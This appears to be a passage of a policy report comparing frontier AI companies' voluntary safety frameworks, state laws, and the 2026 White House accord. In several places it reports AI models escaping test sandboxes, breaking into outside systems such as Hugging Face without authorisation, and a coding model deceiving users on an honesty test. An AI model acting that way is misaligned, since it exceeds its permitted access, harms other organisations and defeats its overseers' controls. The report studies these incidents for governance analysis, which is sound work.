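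The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act sets the fines in the table. The Commission has apparently not fined a frontier developer under it yet, at least publicly.

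### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the internal use of its models. The developer must follow that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, though the law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

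Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about each model. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would apparently face no fine under it.

The rule on changes addresses the silent revisions that Zhu found. A large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This is weaker than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required the company to publish a change before it took effect. The law also doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so a company could raise a threshold the week before its new model would cross it and comply by explaining why.

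Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with what this rule and the EU code require. But the summaries sent to the state are exempt from public records requests, so Anthropic's voluntary reports still give the public information that the law doesn't.

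SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check that it follows its framework. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. The state's attorney general, who alone can seek a penalty, must therefore rely largely on company documents, watchdog groups and employees. The law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation.

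### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law copies much of SB 53 word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the law drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier versions and lowers the fines.

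New York is still stricter than California in several ways. Its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. A framework like the long pledge from the start of this report, full of "aims to" and "where appropriate", would probably satisfy California's law, but New York's attorney general could argue that it was not detailed enough. New York also has a new office, funded by developers and housed in the Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules and require additional reports.

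Neither state tells a company where to set its thresholds, which safeguards are good enough or when to stop. Each state's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but not for choosing weak ones.

### Two documents in one company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document for regulators. Anthropic calls the RSP "voluntary" and meets its legal duties partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and also kept its Preparedness Framework.

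Companies have ordinary reasons to do this. Legislators define catastrophic risk in their own way, and a company may want its own policy to cover other dangers or smaller models. The legal documents also restore some subjects that the companies had removed from their voluntary ones. Anthropic's RSP no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or unsupervised cyberattacks, but the company's compliance framework has to, because SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "harmful manipulation".

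OpenAI, however, calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and publishes no tiers for it, although the EU code requires measurable tiers for manipulation and three other risks. The public document only summarizes what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may include the tiers.

The split also makes it less clear which promises a court could enforce. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53. That document includes a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but omits the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level. The omitted rule is OpenAI's most important promise to stop, and it may therefore have no legal force in California.

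The attorney general could reasonably argue that SB 53 covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document, so OpenAI would risk violating it by telling the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it. But a company that openly dropped a voluntary promise would not be making a false statement.

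### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

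OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

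The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores on public tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The critics have the better argument about the text. The framework applies the duty when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI's reading also requires a second ability, for which the framework sets no threshold. But OpenAI did publish its interpretation, and a court might accept it as reasonable and made in good faith. That would help against a charge of making misleading statements, though SB 53 has no exception for reasonable, good-faith conduct when a developer fails to follow its framework.

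The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty seems to have followed by December 2026, so the allegation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the case "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and requires only that it not violate the plan or lie about it.

### The breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI did not have to report

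When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI apparently had no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. The law's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It applies only to a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. A prosecutor could perhaps have argued that the incident qualified, but would have had to show both the deception and the added risk.

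OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to the company on behalf of several states, criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had declined to support a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

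Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, gave a less generous explanation for OpenAI's request, quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argued that the new rules would burden smaller rivals and so protect OpenAI's lead, though he accepted that they might also be needed. The worry about small companies is weaker if legislators keep the existing $500 million revenue limit, which already spares start-ups the law's main duties. The request also served OpenAI by letting it look responsible after a serious failure, but OpenAI's own conduct in July would have tested the rule it asked for.

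California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 is a much more forceful response than the letter. The suit seeks a court order, but SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework or fails to report an incident, so the suit probably relies at least partly on other law.

### Does legal liability make promises vaguer?

A firm promise now carries a risk that it did not carry in 2023. California can fine a large developer that writes "we will" in its framework and then does not follow through. Writing "we may" creates no commitment to breach, so the company's lawyers should prefer that wording, and enforcement could lead developers to promise less.

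The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this could work, because ambiguity was part of OpenAI's defence. Less than four months later, OpenAI published a separate legal document that is very cautiously worded in places. Under the EU code, signatories "will continuously" assess risks, including through light tests at set points in a model's life. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run such tests. It also "may solicit" advice from outside experts, a weaker commitment than even the Preparedness Framework's qualified promise of independent evaluation.

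But OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattack repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI hedges mostly about what it will do, which is also where a breach would be easiest to prove.

Liability explains the weakening of the voluntary frameworks much less well, because much of the weakening came before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google made its hold optional in February 2025, and OpenAI dropped its fixed limit on acceptable risk that April. The companies may have expected legislation, but when Anthropic made its change, Newsom had just vetoed a stricter bill.

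Anthropic did remove its pause commitment after the law took effect, but by then it already had a separate compliance framework, which should have reduced the legal risk of strong wording in the RSP. Its published reasons for the removal did not include liability, though a company might not admit to that motive. The law did influence the new policy in another way, since Anthropic says its "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals borrow from the transparency approach it had promoted for legislation.

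Meta's April 2026 revision fits neither explanation neatly. After SB 53 took effect, Meta deleted its promise to stop developing critical models, but it also added numerical test thresholds that outsiders could cite against it, although it gave them only as examples.

California's fines are also too small to explain much by themselves. The fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, and a company that expects to break a promise can usually revise it first. The EU's fines are far larger, but the AI Office can object if a signatory's tiers are not measurable, so vagueness carries a legal risk there too. Liability has probably made OpenAI's legal document more cautious, but there is little sign so far that it caused the main retreats in the voluntary frameworks. New York may provide a better test from January 2027, when a large developer could be fined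 for describing its safeguards in too little detail.

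## The 2026 White House accord and its first deadlines

While California and New York passed laws, the federal government returned to voluntary promises. In August 2026 it finalized a scheme under which companies can let officials test their models before release. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short accord on how the companies would police themselves, and on 3 December the companies agreed to the first deadlines for carrying it out. They promised to hire outside auditors, which neither the 2023 pledge nor the Seoul text had required, but they did not promise to hold back a dangerous model.

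### The review scheme and the calls to slow down

The testing scheme originated in an executive order of 2 June 2026. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials went through the scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. A company may submit an advanced model to the government up to 30 days before its public release. The government has classified the scheme's threshold, which presumably determines which models to test.

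Government testers don't depend on the company for fees, so their tests could be a better check than a hired auditor's. But the scheme's text is private, so outsiders can't tell what officials are allowed to do if a test goes badly.

Many of the companies' own employees wanted more than testing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They were asking for a way to slow this development, not for an immediate halt.

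In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. Their support had conditions. Hassabis had said he would support a pause only if other leading companies paused too, and Amodei thinks halting AI development altogether is infeasible. A leader can sincerely support a conditional slowdown without changing anything at his own company, because the others have not yet agreed.

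The summer's accidents added to the pressure. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

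### Who wrote the accord and who signed it

The accord's signed text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI. The name is misleading because the term normally means AI far more capable than people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed the same day, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

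The idea seems to have come from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that he began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched it at that dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it.

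If these reports are right, one of the companies wrote the rules for all six in about a week, which would help explain why the text is so short and general. It may also help explain why the text contains no promise to stop, since Meta had deleted its own in April. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had weakened theirs too, so another author might well have left it out.

Six people signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai (Google), Amodei (Anthropic), Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Brockman is OpenAI's president; Altman, its chief executive, was presenting new products at the company's developer conference that day.

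Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both had signed the 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments, so this accord covers fewer of the large American developers than either. They could still join later, as Apple did when it signed the 2023 pledge a year after the first seven companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). No European or Chinese developer signed the accord, though European and Chinese companies had signed in Seoul.

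### The four commitments

The signatories promise "four layers of controls and audits" for frontier models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* marks which wording is quoted directly.

1. Each company will have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch for. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
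2. Each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. Each company will have an independent committee of its board of directors, which will receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

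The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models become more capable.

The first commitment responds directly to the summer's accidents. Its duty to prevent unintended access applies to training as well as public releases, so it probably covers the kind of testing in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. California's law largely did not cover that incident. Because the commitment uses the word "ensure," a company would violate it, on a strict reading, whenever one of its models gets into a system by accident.

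The phrase "as intended" in the second and third commitments allows a safeguard to be judged by the company's own expectations. If a company builds a monitor that it expects to catch six in ten attempts by a model to leave a test environment, and the monitor does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is working as intended. The auditor has no duty to ask whether six in ten is enough, and the accord sets no standard for deciding.

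Such an audit could still be useful. Several of the recent accidents happened because a company was wrong about its own controls. OpenAI, for example, wrongly assumed the model involved in the 20 September escape could not reach the internet. A competent outsider who tested that assumption might have found the gap before the model escaped.

The promise to "empower" an internal team is vaguer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By this account, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but could not make anyone act. A team has real power if it can delay a launch or stop a training run, but the accord doesn't promise the team either ability.

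The board committee could make warnings harder to ignore, because directors would receive reports from auditors as well as executives. It would change little at OpenAI, where a board committee already oversees decisions under the Preparedness Framework. It could matter more at Google, where outsiders have found it unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so even an independent committee would be in a weak position if it opposed him.

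### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he also compared the accord to a constitution. The comparison doesn't fit well, because a constitution normally sets up institutions that can enforce it, and the White House announced no way to enforce the accord.

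Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, according to the Associated Press. By December, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was doing some of this work. Officials are following up on the accord, whereas the governments behind the 2023 and 2024 pledges appointed nobody to follow up on those. But nobody has explained what the task force could do to a company that failed to comply.

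State law may unintentionally give the accord a little legal force. Under California's ban on misleading statements, a company could arguably be fined for falsely telling the public it had hired an independent auditor, but it could not be fined for openly missing the deadline.

The signatories disagree with parts of the administration about what should come next. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as more complete, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had made an earlier House report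 on AI obsolete.

Outside opinion divided along similar lines. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

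Pascal's objection is hard to answer from the accord's text. The companies face the same competitive pressure after signing as before, and a company that did a less thorough audit would save time and money at little risk. The best reply is that companies can start work under an accord immediately, while Congress had produced nothing in three years, but this depends on the companies doing the work.

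### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published a list that evening. Stan sets out five items.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Firm |
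| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The companies had four weeks to meet the first three deadlines. That is very little time to choose an auditor for frontier models, agree on what it may see and sign a contract. Companies that already work with outside evaluators have an advantage. OpenAI, for example, can build on its November pilot with four evaluators. The deadline will probably be harder for xAI to meet, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a substantial safety team.

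The only soft deadline is for the board meeting, which is strange because getting a few directors to meet within two months is surely easier than setting safety standards for frontier models. The companies may just have wanted to avoid promising their directors' time. But the board's review is the last of the four layers, and the one that is supposed to make executives fix what the others find.

Somewhat oddly, companies must hire auditors by the end of December, a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor could use that month to help a company write better standards, but it would then be less independent when it had to judge them.

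Those standards are "internal", so each company can set its own minimum. Two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, had written to Clayton in November asking for common security standards as part of a national strategy on AI and cyberattacks. The companies' regular meetings might produce common standards, but the accord sets no date for this.

The White House also changed some of the wording. The September text covers models' "capabilities and alignment", but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a December promise of controls that "monitor the alignment of models". A company could keep the December promise without measuring how much its model would help someone make a weapon. In September the companies promised to prevent models from hacking or gaining access in "unintended" ways, while the December wording refers to access in "unexpected"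 ways. These differences may well come from careless summarising in a press statement, and the September text still applies. They would matter if companies began reporting their progress against the December version.

### What the deadlines leave open

No date has been set for the auditors to start or finish their work. A company could hire one on 31 December, give it access the following summer and still have met every deadline so far. The deadlines cover hiring an auditor but not acting on what the auditor finds.

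The published commitments don't require a company to release the audit, a summary of it or the auditor's name. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but an unpublished audit can't do much to provide it. Anthropic's own policy is better on this point because outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish their criticisms.

The companies also did not define "independent". An auditor might earn most of its income from one developer, or employ people who hope to work there. It might have access only to released models, although the summer's accidents mostly happened in testing. Companies have commercial and security reasons to limit access, but an auditor that can't examine unreleased models can't check the controls on training that the first commitment requires.

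In January, outsiders should be able to check fairly easily whether each company has a roadmap, because each has to announce one. The public may have to rely on the companies' word for the other four items.

The consequences of missing a deadline are also unclear. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but says the repercussions, if any, are unknown. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding, which seems more accurate.

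### Compared with the pledges of 2023 and 2024

| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026, with December dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models beyond the industry frontier | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models", in training and deployment |
| Trigger | None | Thresholds that each company sets | None |
| Requirement | Test, report, protect weights | The same in outline, plus a framework by February 2025 and a refusal to proceed above a threshold | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee |
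| Exceptions | Dangerous findings may stay private | Some commercial information may too, and approaches "may evolve" | None stated |
| Checker | None | None | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board |
| Breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The accord goes furthest beyond earlier commitments in requiring each signatory to have an auditor. In 2023 the companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, but nobody outside had to examine whether a company was keeping its other promises. In Seoul they only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The audit requirement is also firmer than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company seeks independent evaluation only when it thinks a deployment warrants it. Legislators in California and New York had dropped compulsory audits from their bills, so in this respect the six companies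 have promised more than either state's law requires.

The dates are also an improvement on the 2023 pledge, which had none. The Seoul text had one important deadline, which seems to have led several companies to publish frameworks, so there is reason to expect the December dates to have some effect. But some companies met the Seoul deadline with documents that contained very little, and the same could happen with the December dates.

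The accord is much weaker than the Seoul text on when a company must stop developing or deploying a model. Five of the six signatories had promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Nvidia made the same promise when it joined the Seoul commitments in early 2025. The accord has no thresholds. If an auditor reports that a company's controls have failed, the company must fix them, but it may keep training and selling the model in the meantime. The accord does not cancel or mention the Seoul promise.

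The signatories also left out several duties from the 2023 pledge, including protecting model weights and publishing a report on each significant new release. All of them except xAI still have those duties under the 2023 pledge, if it has any force. California's law now requires large developers to publish a report with each new model, so omitting the reporting duty matters less than it would have in 2023.

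The accord's lack of exceptions does little to strengthen it. As with the 2023 pledge, a competitor clause would have had little effect, because the accord does not require any company to give up a model or delay development.

The accord also does not address the pace of development, the main subject of the employees' letter and of Amodei's call in September. This was a missed opportunity, because several leaders had said they would slow down if their competitors did, and most of those competitors were at the table with the president. An agreement to slow down together could have met their condition. The absence of Chinese developers and Trump's wish for the industry to press ahead were reasons not to try. Amodei told reporters afterwards that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

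### The Dumfries House Principles

Some of the same companies signed another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, in Britain in early December. The principles began with a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that focuses on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft had not joined the White House accord.

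In the ten principles, the companies promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. They also endorse prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether the principles are binding. They cover many more concerns than the accord, but it is far harder to check whether a model is honest by design than whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. Their main value may be as a public statement that critics can quote back to the companies. Hassabis, for instance, used the occasion to argue against building AI as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity" that people might lose control of.

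## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the wording changed

Several firm promises became weaker between 2023 and 2026, while other duties grew. Outside reviewers graded the companies several times during part of that period, and their grades are a rough check on whether the companies became more or less careful overall. The longest series of grades is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

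### Four rounds of grades

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six domains, including one on safety frameworks, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grade, then the framework grade, for the five companies that have published a framework.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
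|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C, D+ | C+, C | C+, C+ | C+, B- |
| OpenAI | D+, D- | C, C | C+, C+ | C, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+, D- | C-, D+ | C, C+ | C, C |
| Meta | F, F | D, D+ | D, D+ | D+, C- |
| xAI | D-, F | D, D+ | D, D+ | F, D |

Of the other four companies in the 2026 edition, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

Most of the improvement came early. Meta and xAI had not published frameworks when the experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), so their rise by July 2025 largely reflects the Seoul deadline. Since then the leaders' overall scores have barely moved. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 out of 4.3 in the last three editions. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute still calls the new score a C+ in one passage.

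The reviewers were much more critical of how companies had handled particular promises. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) said in July 2025 that companies had abandoned earlier voluntary commitments. A year later, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

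Anthropic's framework grade rose to its highest level in the first edition published after the company dropped its general pause commitment. Meta's grade also rose after the company deleted its promise to stop.

The choice of indicators helps explain this. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute used eight indicators for frameworks, one of which was "conditional pauses". The later editions use four broad indicators taken from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A company that drops a commitment to pause but adds threat models and outside review can therefore score higher. The index is a reasonable guide to how thorough a framework is, but it is a poor way to check whether a firm commitment is still in place.

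### How far to trust the grades

A one-step change in the Future of Life Institute's grades, such as from C+ to B-, means little. OpenAI has not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but its framework grade rose from C to C+ that year. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI's framework a D+. In July 2026 the grade fell to a D, although the reviewers' evidence sheets still listed the same August 2025 text, which xAI had replaced on 31 December 2025.

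The method has also changed between editions. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the number of panel members went from seven to six, then eight, then seven. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims. It does not grade spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely publish that figure.

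The institute is also an advocacy organisation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This directly affects at least one indicator used in the grades, which records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A reader who thinks that call is mistaken has a good reason to discount the overall grade. But the finding about pause promises doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

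Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using open weights can build in the controls they need, and that a handful of companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone else. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a provider stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul or why it left the institute's survey unanswered. A developer arguably needs a framework more if it can't recall a model after release.

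SaferAI's own scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell between October 2024 and its second round in 2025, while both companies' framework grades in the index rose over roughly the same months. In that second round, Anthropic came first with 35 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". SaferAI may have become stricter, and the index had changed its indicators, so neither trend is strong evidence by itself. Stelling and colleagues' scores can't show whether the frameworks improved, because they cover only one version of each.

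### Promises that depend on rivals

The four companies that weakened their pause promises did so differently. Anthropic replaced a general duty with two narrow ones, Google deleted a sentence about pausing work, Meta removed a few words, and OpenAI replaced a fixed limit on risk with its own judgement. All four kept or added duties to test models and report on them.

Three of the four also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

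| Company | What triggers the clause | What the company may relax | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival with weaker safeguards poses a serious risk to the world | Its required safeguards | The overall danger from AI, including its own models |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It lacks good evidence that it has a clear lead, or that all its close rivals are safe | Nothing formally, but it need not delay a highly capable model | Its reasons for going ahead, in a Risk Report |
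| OpenAI, since April 2025 | It has confirmed that a rival built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards in the same area, if overall risk does not rise meaningfully and it stays safer than the rival | The change, and support for its claim to be safer |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Equally capable models elsewhere have weaker security or few safeguards | Its security level, and its safeguards against misuse | Nothing specific |
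| Meta, since April 2026 | No clear clause about rivals | Protection of a critical model's weights, if it is not "commercially practicable" | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest to invoke quietly, and Google's is the easiest. One of the index's reviewers thought every developer had made strict application of its commitments depend on competitors. This seems overstated for Meta, although strong competition could make expensive security less practicable.

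Karnofsky and others recommended competitor clauses partly so that companies could keep the rest of their promises under pressure. So far this has not worked very well. No company seems to have publicly invoked its clause, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment even though it already had such a clause. In other disputed cases, companies have relied on a favourable reading of their own rules, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

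Gallagher describes a clearer example at xAI. The company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. This is a weak excuse, since a model that writes and runs code can do considerable damage if it deceives its users. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

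The evidence against Google is less conclusive. On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new assessment after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher and her colleagues asked about this, Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to them that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If Google did the additional tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise, because the framework doesn't require it to publish them.

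### When does it pay to pause?

Companies often defend competitor clauses by saying that pausing alone is pointless. A small example shows when this is right. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each have a dangerous model whose safeguards are not ready, and each can pause or go ahead. The payoffs below, also invented, combine each company's profits with its share of the harm from an accident. Alder's payoff is listed first.

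| | Birch pauses | Birch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Alder goes ahead** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies would rather pause together (6 each) than both race (3 each). But if Birch races, Alder gets 0 by pausing and 3 by racing. The public also gains less than it might expect if Alder pauses alone, since Birch still releases its dangerous model.

An unconditional promise from Alder doesn't help, because Birch would get 8 by going ahead and only 6 by pausing too. Alder might do better with a conditional promise to pause for as long as it sees Birch pausing. Suppose that Birch makes the same promise, that the companies choose again every quarter, and that the race has a probability *p* of continuing for another quarter each time. If both keep pausing, each can expect a total of

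6 + 6*p* + 6*p*² + … = 6 / (1 − *p*).

If Alder secretly goes ahead and Birch notices after one quarter, Alder gets 8 once and then 3 in every later quarter, for an expected total of

8 + 3*p* / (1 − *p*).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if *p* is at least 0.4. If Birch needs two quarters to notice, Alder collects 8 twice, and the condition becomes *p*² ≥ 0.4, so *p* must be at least about 0.63. When cheating takes longer to notice, the promise holds only if Alder expects the race to last longer.

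A conditional promise is stable if the companies can check on each other quickly and neither expects the race to end soon. Frontier developers have trouble meeting either condition. Anthropic admits that it will often not know what its rivals are doing. A company that expects automated research to give it a permanent lead within months may think there will be little time for anyone to retaliate if it breaks its promise.

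The pause proposals that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind supported in 2026 don't solve these problems. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time, on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to pause first. The companies also didn't say what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. This is like the two companies in the example agreeing that 6 is better than 3 without either building a way to monitor the other.

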